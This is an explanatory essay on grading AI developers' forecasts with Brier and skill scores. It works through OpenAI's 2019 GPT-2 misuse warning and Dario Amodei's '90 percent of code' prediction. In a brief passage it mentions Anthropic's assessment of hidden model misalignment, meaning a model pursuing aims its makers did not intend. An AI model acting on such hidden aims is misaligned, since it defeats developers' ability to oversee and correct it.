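# Scoring AI developers' judgment from their past predictions about capability and risk

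## What scoring a developer's judgment involves

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly predict what coming models will do, warn that some are dangerous, and say at launch that the remaining risk is acceptable. Such claims date back to at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Outsiders can check few of these claims at the time, so they mostly have to trust the developer. Scoring a developer's judgment means collecting the claims and later comparing them with what happened. The past predictions and their outcomes make up the developer's track record.

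The question matters in practice because several companies can each build and release a powerful model. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that a month earlier the Chinese company Moonshot had announced a model that trailed only one rival on a widely used index. Moonshot also promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Governments have some say, but in the following cases the companies had already built the models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models.

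Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this arrangement is risky even among well-meaning parties. Suppose each of N agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each takes it if its own estimate of the step's value is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, and each agent has probability p of wrongly thinking it good, then the chance that at least one agent takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A lone agent then takes the harmful step about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, at least one takes it almost exactly half the time, and with five, 58 percent of the time. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased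 towards action, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken, and that estimate is usually too high.

Unlike these agents, companies have money at stake, which presumably makes matters worse. The model also assumes that every agent's errors have the same spread, which a track record could test. If one of the five agents has errors twice as wide as the others', it errs 31 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one agent errs rises from 58 to 65 percent. If instead one agent has errors half as wide, that chance falls only to 51 percent, because the other four can still act. So a company with excellent judgment does little for general safety by being careful on its own. Knowing whose judgment is good helps more if it changes which companies regulators watch closely or whose objections other companies heed.

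Morales (2026), in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, relays a report that staff at AI companies worry that executives are "out of touch" with how severe the risks are. This does not show that the executives are wrong. The employees' alarm is also a prediction, and one could score it the same way.

### Knowledge, judgment and candour

"Good judgment" here covers at least three things. The first is knowing how fast models will improve. The second is foreseeing what people will do with the models and what will go wrong. The third is candor, meaning that the developer's public statements match what its leaders believe.

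There is some evidence that knowledge of the technology and good judgment about its consequences don't always go together. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Yet most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now and have so far been right. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that those who predicted rapid improvement were correct but asks where the growth and the job losses are. A developer that predicted the improvement has earned some trust in its forecasts of the next model's abilities,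 but rather less in its forecasts of that model's effects on the world.

The choice of predictions matters a lot. *2025 in ai predictions*, jessicata's yearly review on the forum LessWrong, found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, which looks like the opposite of Todd's result. But the review collects notable public statements, and jessicata concedes that people who make those are more likely to expect something dramatic. Todd relied heavily on survey panels. According to *the track record of futurists seems fine*, an earlier project on futurists tried to avoid selection bias by scoring Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were not famous only for having been right.

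Candour is harder to assess because an outcome can show whether a prediction was right, but not whether the developer believed it. A chief executive who privately gives an event a 30 percent chance but publicly calls it likely gets full credit if it happens.

Scoring a developer's judgment also requires separating predictions about capability from predictions about risk. A capability prediction concerns what a system will be able to do, and a test can often settle it. Todd estimated in 2025 that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94 percent by September 2026. A risk prediction concerns harm, which depends on attackers, safeguards and luck as well as on the model. Harm may also depend on the prediction itself, because a warning can look false afterwards if it led people to take precautions that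 worked.

Some statements are about both capability and risk. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that AI capabilities able to cause a very serious incident would seemingly arrive that year. jessicata graded this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But his prediction was about capabilities that *could* cause such an incident, and a year without one does not show that the capabilities were missing.

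### System cards and capability thresholds

Many of the developers' claims about risk appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks at launch. A system card is usually based on a safety framework, a standing policy that sets capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain such thresholds. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with published frameworks.

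The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the promises "if-then commitments". The developer tests what the model can do before adding protections. If the results reach a threshold, it adds the safeguards its policy prescribes and then assesses the remaining risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI followed this process for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as "High", added safeguards, set up a trusted access programme and published the results in the system card. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced about two weeks earlier, completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none. Anthropic may have taken other precautions, but nobody can compare the two companies'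 judgment by counting the thresholds their models crossed.

Developers sometimes treat a model as past a threshold as a precaution, because they cannot show that it is not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. A developer might reasonably take that position while thinking there is only a 10 percent chance that the model has the dangerous ability, so a grader would be wrong to read it as a confident forecast of danger.

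Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Across the revisions that Zhu could score, developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of material changes, or 30 percent if vague mentions count. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its more recent revisions, which show every change of wording. Still, anyone who scores an old claim that a model was below a threshold has to find out which version of the threshold the developer meant.

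### How a score works

Scoring begins with resolution, which means deciding by a stated rule whether a prediction came true. In self-resolution, the party that made the prediction also makes this decision. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, resolves its own forecasts and publishes the tally: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Such a tally is easy to read, but it ignores confidence, so a forecaster who gave an event a 55 percent chance gets the same credit if it happens as one who gave it 99 percent.

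The Brier score takes confidence into account. For each prediction one subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability, squares the difference, and then averages over all N predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. jessicata's review includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, an AI engineer, who gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 0.5. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2 and that many people now use half of it.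 Two graders' results are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. With a belief of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. If a grader averaged the unsquared distances instead, stating 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42, and falsely claiming certainty would give only 0.30.

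A scoring rule is proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the formal definitions. The Brier score is strictly proper, but this encourages honesty only as far as the forecaster cares about the score. In the example, exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 worsens the score by 0.04 on average, which a company may gladly accept if it is seeking investors or lighter regulation.

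Very small probabilities are also hard to score. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. If no disaster happens, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. After a disaster, the second developer's penalty would be far heavier, but without one, the two developers' logarithmic scores are also nearly the same.

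An average score combines several qualities, including calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Checking this requires enough resolved predictions, which forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) still lack, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

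A score therefore needs a baseline, which is a simple forecast to compare against, such as a trend line or "no change". Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) uses it to compare ways of predicting extreme temperatures. If the forecaster's Brier score is 0.15 and the baseline's is 0.20, the skill score is 0.25, meaning the forecaster's error was a quarter lower than the baseline's. A negative skill score means the baseline did better.

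How good an AI forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. He often forecast something in between, and the faster trend held. A company leader who predicted rapid progress looks very prescient compared with a baseline of "no change", but may have done no more than extend the faster trend line.

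### What a prediction needs before anyone can score it

To receive a Brier score without guesswork, a prediction needs:

- an event, described so that two strangers would agree whether it had happened;
- a date by which it is to happen;
- a probability, as a number;
- a judge, meaning a person, body or published measurement, named in advance, that settles the matter.

Most developer statements lack at least one of a clear event, a date, a probability and a named judge. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. He gave a fairly clear date but no probability or judge, and the event proved open to interpretation. jessicata marked the prediction false and ruled out counting lines of code as the measure, but a commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural reading of "90 percent of the code". AI Forecast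 Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small public record that gives its grading rules with each entry, also lists the prediction as a miss. The two graders' agreement gives the verdict some support, though each had to decide after the fact what Amodei had predicted. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, did give a probability when he put the chance of artificial general intelligence within three years at 50 percent, but the event is unclear because people use the term for very different levels of ability.

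Defining an event precisely may not be enough to score a prediction about it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones that could be well defined. The attempt failed because the public evidence did not allow the intended analysis of progress without strong extra assumptions. If the tests change, later results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

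Statements about risk tend to be the hardest to grade. In its headings, Anthropic's August report describes one kind of hidden misalignment (a model's having aims its makers did not intend) as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". When a developer gives no number for such a word, the grader has to impute a probability. If one grader reads "unlikely" as 0.3 and another reads it as 0.1, and the event happens, the same statement scores 0.49 with the first grader and 0.81 with the second. With hidden misalignment, it may also be a long time before anyone can tell whether the event happened.

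## The staged release of GPT-2, scored claim by claim

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is a convenient first record to grade. It is short and public, it is more than seven years old, and OpenAI later released the very model it had warned about. In February 2019 the company had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), over ten times as many as its predecessor. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in mostly coherent prose. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), seven of the company's researchers explained that they would withhold it for fear of misuse and publish a much smaller version instead. They could imagine people using such models to:

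- write misleading news articles;
- impersonate others online;
- mass-produce abusive or faked posts for social media;
- mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

The researchers attached no dates or probabilities to the claims on this list and did not say who would judge them. They wrote of "these models", which could mean GPT-2 or large language models in general, and the score depends on which they meant. They also used a weaker verb for the harms than for the benefits, writing that they could "imagine" the misuses but "anticipate" writing assistants and better chatbots. They said of their release decision that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today".

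Jack Clark, one of the seven and then OpenAI's policy director, did give a reporter a timeframe. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), he estimated that the technology would take one or two years to mature, after which "it could be used for disinformation or propaganda".

OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same model. It expected that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. In May it released a second, larger version and named its approach "staged release", in which the public would get successively bigger models while OpenAI and outside partners studied the effects of each. The third version followed in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

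| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, so that later developers would have a full example of a staged release to learn from.

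### What researchers measured in those nine months

The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. It is an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to run from 1 to 10.

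On the original four-point questions, the medium model averaged about 2.7 and the full model about 3.0. The difference between the two largest models was small enough to be chance, and OpenAI cited it as a reason to release the full one. That reasoning works only if the 774-million-parameter model released in August was itself safe, because if that model was already too convincing, the full model was too.

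The scores are also weak evidence of how much damage the stories could do, because a paid reader's opinion of one article doesn't show how such articles would affect an election campaign. One reader of a medium-model story complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, though none suggested that a machine had written it.

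GPT-2 did better when a person chose its best samples. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Solaiman and colleagues instead report around 75 percent for the real articles and for selected samples from each of the two larger models. The two accounts may describe different groups of readers. On either account, a propagandist who read through twenty drafts could get a passable news story.

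Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism, tested whether GPT-2 could write propaganda. Its researchers further trained a separate copy of the model on each of four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), then had each copy continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results mostly kept to the vocabulary and views of their sources, with occasional lapses, as when the white supremacist copy briefly attacked Christianity. So by October 2019 there was decent evidence that GPT-2 *could* produce two of the four things on OpenAI's list, fake news and faked political posts.

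It was harder to tell how well anyone could detect such text. OpenAI built a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time in a test where half the samples came from the full model and half from people. Where machine-written text is rarer, most of the detector's flags could be false. Suppose one post in 100 on a website is machine-written and the detector errs 5 percent of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about one in eleven would be false. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy.

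By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. According to his *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, it performed significantly worse than the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their full-size model in August (*OpenGPT-2*), about three months before OpenAI released its own. Leahy and OpenAI held their models back, but one group that disagreed was enough to put one online, which is the situation Bostrom and colleagues worried about.

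Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Its staff found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but this had died down by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse, and in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought". AI developers rarely state in writing, within a year, that part of their own warning was too strong. However, the monitoring could not detect much of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2, according to their report.

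### The dispute in 2019

Some critics thought GPT-2 wasn't dangerous enough to withhold. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily write fake news without AI. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued the case at more length in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, has to be restricted because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout. But he thought a deceptive technology, such as Photoshop, loses most of its power once everyone knows what it can do, so the best defense is to spread it widely. He added that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse.

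The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized how the company had justified it. EFF objected that OpenAI had published bullet points without a rigorous risk assessment and had let journalists, but not academics, try the full model. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the vendor has fixed it. No such fix was coming for the threat to society's trust in text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

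Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried more about short comments that create a false impression of public support than about long fake articles, which GPT-2 did not write consistently. Someone had already flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, but these were detectable because they followed almost the same format. GPT-2 could vary such comments at almost no cost. Zelikman also rejected the comparison with Photoshop, because people mainly inform each other through words and can hardly treat every comment as a possible fake.

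Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was undecided about the delay. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) liked the security comparison that EFF disliked, because a delay gives people time to prepare. But he estimated that an attacker could train the model in a month with about 80 graphics processors, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each. That would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. A foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but small organizations trying to defend against one might not be able to.

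Zelikman expected a version of the model to be online within a few months, and Howard expected a replication to take at least a couple of months. Both were about right, since the Brown model appeared after six months. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI had been unsure whether other labs would publish similar systems, and how quickly. Given the Cornell results, Zhang seems to have been too dismissive of the samples, at least those that a person had selected. But he was right that no visible wave of misuse would soon follow.

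By August the debate had shifted from whether GPT-2 was dangerous to whether its staged release set a useful precedent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, calling the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might help with future models. Others had dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students who built the Brown model, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

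OpenAI's own detection research partly supports Cohen. Detectors trained on the output of small models did worse on text from larger ones, so a defender who had only the small model was at a disadvantage. But in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 text samples per setting from all four models, which a defender could use to train a detector without having the full model.

### Clark's verdict after five years

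In 2024 Clark revisited the list in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that everything on it had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He said he and his colleagues had overestimated how soon these things would happen and, judging by events so far, how significant they would be. In his view, people who forecast AI risks often predict the kind of misuse correctly but do badly at predicting when it will happen, how widespread it will be and how much harm it will do.

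Clark blames the timing error partly on the kind of attacker OpenAI had imagined. Its staff had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but very few groups have OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT let people generate text without any technical knowledge. Solaiman and colleagues came close to predicting this in November 2019, apparently helped by nine months of looking at the evidence. They expected that someone would eventually build a simple public tool for producing text at scale, which unskilled people could misuse, but said they could not predict when.

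The list also left out low-grade content that people publish to make money, which Clark now considers probably the most disruptive use of language models. Most of this content isn't malicious, so a list of malicious uses was unlikely to include it. Scoring the four listed claims can't reveal the omission, because a Brier score covers only the predictions someone made. OpenAI did add that there might be applications it couldn't yet anticipate, but that statement would have been true whatever happened.

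Clark is judging his own predictions, and he names no specific cases for the four misuses. A stricter grader would want at least one documented case for each, even though it is easy to believe that spammers have used language models. His admission that the harms were late and mild is less flattering to him and so perhaps more credible. However, he was also arguing in 2024 against licensing AI developers and other strict policies, and an example of exaggerated risk helped that argument. His judgment of severity also predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't cover how much harm AI-written spam and influence operations have done since.

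He also criticizes the evidence behind the list more harshly than most of OpenAI's critics did. Someone had compared synthetic news with real news, but nobody had run an experiment on impersonation, so outsiders could not tell whether the impersonation item was a finding or a guess.

Clark also suspects that fewer people would have built models like GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it. His examples are Salesforce's CTRL, the Brown students' OpenGPT-2, and GROVER, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenGPT-2 fits his claim well, as its announcement has the subtitle "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset the students assembled for it almost 500,000 times a month. GROVER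 fits less well, because its developers also held back their larger versions at first and shared them with selected researchers, much as OpenAI had done. Several companies also wanted large language models for their own reasons, so some replication would have happened anyway.

The cost of training fell so quickly that no developer could have held the technology back for long. Clark cites an estimate, which agrees with Howard's, that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019. Clark puts the cost in 2024 at about $250, a 200-fold drop in five years.

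### Two readings of the same warning

OpenAI never stated probabilities for the four misuse claims, so a grader has to choose them to calculate a Brier score. We use 0.7 for each, assuming that a company wouldn't withhold its best model over something it thought unlikely.

The grader then has to decide what OpenAI predicted. One reading is that people would eventually use some language model in each of these ways. If Clark is right that they have, the outcome is 1 for each claim, and each scores

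(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

Another reading is that people would use GPT-2 itself in each of these ways within a year of its release. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, and Clark attributes most of the later misuse to better systems, so the outcome is 0 and each claim scores

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25 on both readings. Against that baseline, OpenAI's skill score is 0.64 on the first reading and −0.96 on the second, so whether the company looks like a good forecaster or a terrible one depends on how the grader reads the same four sentences. A grader who cannot choose can weight the two readings, but the warning then beats the baseline only if the first reading gets more than 60 percent of the weight.

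The probability a grader attributes to OpenAI matters just as much. "Can also imagine" is weak language that a grader might reasonably translate as 0.3. The scores then swap: OpenAI gets 0.49 if any model counts and 0.09 if only GPT-2 counts. On the second reading, the company scores better because it doubted its own warning, which is an odd reason to credit its judgment. The decision to withhold the model doesn't rule out a probability that low, since it was a precaution.

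The coin is also too easy to beat on the first reading, because a claim with no deadline and no restriction to a particular model could hardly fail. Howard wrote in 2019 that he was sure people would use the technology maliciously. If he had put that at 0.95, he would have scored 0.0025 on the same reading, far better than OpenAI's 0.09. The second reading may be narrower than anything OpenAI meant. Its outcome of 0 is also a little uncertain, because OpenAI's published monitoring stopped when the full model came out, and Clark wrote "mostly", not "entirely".

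Clark's remark to MIT Technology Review avoids some of this, since its window of one or two years from February 2019 closes in February 2021. But his prediction that the technology "could be used" for disinformation is ambiguous. If he meant that it would be capable of this, the Middlebury experiment arguably confirmed the prediction within eight months. His own retrospective counts against the prediction if he meant that people would use it that way at scale. Brundage's 2025 prediction about dangerous capabilities has the same ambiguity.

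Two other predictions in the February announcement hold up better. The researchers expected performance on language tasks to keep improving with more data and computing power. This came true on almost any reading, and at a probability of 0.7 it scores 0.09. They also expected writing assistants and better chatbots. By November 2019 people had used GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and build chatbots, so the predicted benefits pass the narrow test that the predicted misuses fail. OpenAI's researchers seem to have understood the technology and its legitimate users better than the people who might abuse it.

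### Why the quiet year proves so little

No visible wave of misuse followed GPT-2 in 2019. The delay may have prevented harm by keeping the full model from abusers while others built detectors and grew more skeptical, or no serious harm may have been coming and the delay achieved nothing. Both explanations predict a quiet year equally well, so the quiet alone is not evidence for one over the other. OpenAI's release of the model in stages does provide some further evidence.

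The 774-million-parameter model was public from August. Readers found its stories almost as credible as the full model's, so if the full model had been about to cause a wave of fake news, the August model should have caused at least a small one. OpenAI saw none in the next three months, and the Brown model was also public for most of that time. Anyone could download the full model after November, but in 2024 Clark traced most of the misuse to later systems. This favors the view that GPT-2 was not going to do much harm, at least in the hands of ordinary spammers and trolls.

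This evidence isn't conclusive. Three months is a short time to build a spam operation, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that fitting such tools into existing operations is slow. A defender of the delay can also argue that people had had nine months to prepare by November, so the lack of visible misuse after the full release was partly a result of the delay.

OpenAI's monitoring could also have missed misuse. Suppose a grader starts with a 50 percent chance that some capable group misused GPT-2 in 2019, and a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would have caught such a group by watching forums. (Both numbers are invented.) If OpenAI found nothing, the chance that a group misused the model falls only to 41 percent. State agencies rarely discuss their plans on public forums, so the chance of catching them was presumably much lower than 30 percent, and finding nothing is even weaker evidence that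 they didn't misuse the model.

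## Lab leaders' dated forecasts of AI capability

OpenAI's list of misuses had no dates, so a grader could make it look good or bad by choosing a deadline. Since then, the heads of AI companies have often named a year, or even a month, by which AI would be able to do something, and several of those deadlines have passed. Most of these forecasts still don't specify exactly what has to happen and where, which matters about as much as the date.

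### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei was asked about jobs and said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do and how to design it. The six months ended on 10 September 2025 and the twelve months on 10 March 2026.

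Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He could have meant:

- all the code that anyone writes;
- the code at Anthropic;
- the code of some teams at Anthropic and at its customers.

If he meant all code, he was clearly wrong. In early September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures are also far below 90 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025. She also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29 percent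 of Python functions by US users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Amodei has defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of Anthropic's merged code, which is code that programmers add to a shared codebase, and thought a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company-wide share might be nearer 90 percent if it included every single-use script, though few people would count code that way.

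Greenblatt based his figure of 50 percent on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so it is an informed guess. Anthropic's later figures make it fairly plausible. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, but a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 percent. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

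| Date | Share of Anthropic's code that AI wrote | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits (merged code) | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | about 50% (merged code) | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic's spokesperson |
| May 2026 | over 80% (merged code) | Anthropic |

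The highest figures come from individuals speaking off the cuff, and the lower ones from the company's official statements. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the 90 percent forecast had come true at Anthropic. Three months later Anthropic put the figure at "over 80 percent". This doesn't strictly contradict him, but the company would probably have said so if it had passed 90 percent. Amodei also told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", though it had been eleven. This was presumably a slip, but it moves the deadline from September to November or December 2025, when his claim would have been easier to defend.

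If Amodei meant only some teams, by Greenblatt's account the forecast had come true by October, perhaps on time. But that would be a very weak forecast, and few people who heard "90 percent of the code" in March would have understood it that way.

To score the forecast, Greenblatt had to infer a probability. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half, so he put Amodei's probability for the six-month deadline at roughly 65 percent. The forecast's Brier score is 0.42 if it failed, or 0.12 if "some teams" is enough for it to count as correct. Greenblatt had expected it to fail and estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. Winning by one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did. Amodei's implied probability of failure was 35 percent, so Greenblatt's must have been somewhat above 70 percent. One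 bit is a modest margin, and good forecasters lose by that much fairly often.

Amodei's forecasts beat a baseline of "no change", narrowly at first and then by a wide margin. Assuming Anthropic's share started at 3 percent and had reached about 50 percent by October 2025, as Greenblatt estimated, Amodei was off by 40 points and "no change" by 47. By May 2026 the share was over 80 percent, so "essentially all" was off by less than 20 points and "no change" by at least 77. Amodei foresaw a very steep rise but got its date wrong by several months or more. Greenblatt had guessed that a reasonable version of the 90 percent milestone would take nine to 15 months from March 2025, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026.

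The blogger John Gruber graded the twelve-month forecast when it came due, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He thought Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of all new lines of code by then, though he gave no data for this. He also said that people were using AI to build programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose programmers write a million lines, as they did the year before, and AI adds nine million lines of new software. AI's share is then 90 percent, although it has taken over none of the programmers' work.

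So the forecast could come true without the consequences that listeners cared about. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast with AI writing 90 percent of their code. Anthropic's staff reported in autumn 2025 that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40 percent, when it was probably already writing most of their merged code. Amodei accepted much of this in his conversation with Patel. He called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones: all lines of code, 90 percent of engineers' tasks from start to finish, all of those tasks, and 90 percent less demand for engineers. He complained that people had heard the last of these when he meant only 90 percent of lines. The transcript from March 2025 partly supports him, since he said that programmers would still have work, but he didn't tell that audience how weak the criterion was.

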